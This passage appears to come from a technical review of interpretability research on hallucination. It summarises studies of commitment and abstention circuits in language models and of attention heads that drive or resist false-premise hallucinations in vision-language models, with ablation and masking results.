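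The circuit contained 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%, and about a quarter of the circuit's components were feed-forward layers. Commitment components tended to come earlier than abstention components. Nguyen and colleagues write that they outnumbered abstention components by more than two to one at 60% to 70% of each model's depth. Their detailed results show a ratio that high in only four of the ten models, although commitment components were more numerous in all ten.

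Their explanation is that commitment builds up early and that later signals to abstain are too weak to reverse it. Their evidence comes from amplifying components by up to three times. Amplifying the abstention components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the commitment components reduced wrongful abstentions to 21.0%, but raised the share of unanswerable questions answered to 41.8%.

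Ablating the abstention components made the models answer more, as expected, with 17.1% of decisions switching from abstaining to answering and 7.8% switching the other way. But ablating the commitment components unexpectedly also made the models answer more, with 31.7% of decisions switching to answering and 3.4% to abstaining.

This is partly because the labels depend on how a component's contribution differs between the two kinds of question, not on whether it pushes the model towards answering or abstaining. In one illustration, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as an abstention component, although it pushes the model towards answering in both cases.

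The definition of the margin may also matter, because only 17 tokens count as abstaining and every other token counts as answering. Damage that makes a model produce an arbitrary word will therefore usually count as commitment. This could help explain why both ablations led to more answers. It could also explain why amplifying commitment components 100 times nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions in most models, while amplifying abstention components 100 times left many unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues interpret that contrast as a sign that abstention signals are inherently weaker. Removing random components and counting how many decisions switch in each direction would help test whether the definition of the margin is responsible instead.

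One of their examples shows how this kind of error differs from a contextual hallucination. A passage about a Scottish election says that many of Labour's key figures did not return to parliament. Asked whose key figures did return, Ministral-3B replied that Labour's did not. The dataset labels the question unanswerable, so this counts as a failure to abstain, but the passage fully supports the reply. The circuit's components together favoured abstaining by 5.2, yet the whole model favoured answering by 1.4, so other parts of the model outweighed the circuit.

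The study is good evidence that some unsupported answers involve a poor decision about whether to answer, and that better reading alone wouldn't prevent them. The classifier improved results by only 7 to 8 points with documents, compared with 22 on KUQ. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about the ultrasound. Many of RAGTruth's baseless additions, such as an unsupported detail in an otherwise correct summary, fall outside both this study and Chen and colleagues' RAGTruth experiment.

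### Heads that push towards the wrong answer

Masking retrieval heads causes hallucinations, but masking other heads can prevent them. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, found both kinds of effect in five models that read images and text. The models answered questions with a false premise about an image, such as that it shows a dog when it shows a cat. Answers that followed the premise counted as hallucinations.

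Jiang and colleagues first ran each model on the misleading question and on a neutral question about the same image. They copied one head's output from the neutral run into the misleading one and measured the change in

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln p(\text{false answer}) - \ln p(\text{true answer})$$

The head's original output had been promoting the hallucination if $\mathcal{L}$ fell and suppressing it if $\mathcal{L}$ rose. They averaged the change over 256 examples.

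The driving heads had about 1.5 times as much total effect as the resisting heads. Resistance was more concentrated, with the top five resisting heads supplying 27% of it, while the top five driving heads supplied 14% of the driving effect.

They then set heads' outputs to zero while the models answered new questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false premise.

| Model | Driving heads masked | Before masking | After masking |
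|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50 | 44.4 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 47 | 69.0 | 42.9 |
| LLaVA-7B | 64 | 86.4 | 66.1 |

Masking resisting heads raised the rate in all five models, and masking both groups gave a rate in between. Masking random heads changed little. The driving heads were identified using questions about objects, but masking them also reduced errors about objects' attributes and relations by 3 to 32 percentage points.

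This experiment gives more direct evidence about natural failures than masking retrieval heads does, because it removes a suspected cause from a model that already makes the error. The result favours competition between active heads over failed retrieval as the explanation. Some of the heads that drive the error may be copying correctly, but from the false premise in the question. If so, the kind of head that prevents errors by copying from a document could also cause them by copying from a misleading question. This is only a possibility, because Jiang and colleagues make no claim about what information each head carries.

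The comparison with text-only models has limits. Here the false answer comes from the prompt, whereas a model that reads a passage about Taiwan and answers "Germany" takes that answer from memory. The outcomes also differ. Chen and colleagues count answers that state the supported fact, but an answer can avoid a false premise and still be wrong.

Masking driving heads can also harm answers to ordinary questions. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a version that masks them only when a classifier detects a conflict. In LLaVA-7B, this cut the hallucination rate from 86.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy on the neutral questions fell from 63.4% to 56.9%. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the hallucination rate fell from 44.4% to 26.2%, and accuracy fell by only 1.9 points.
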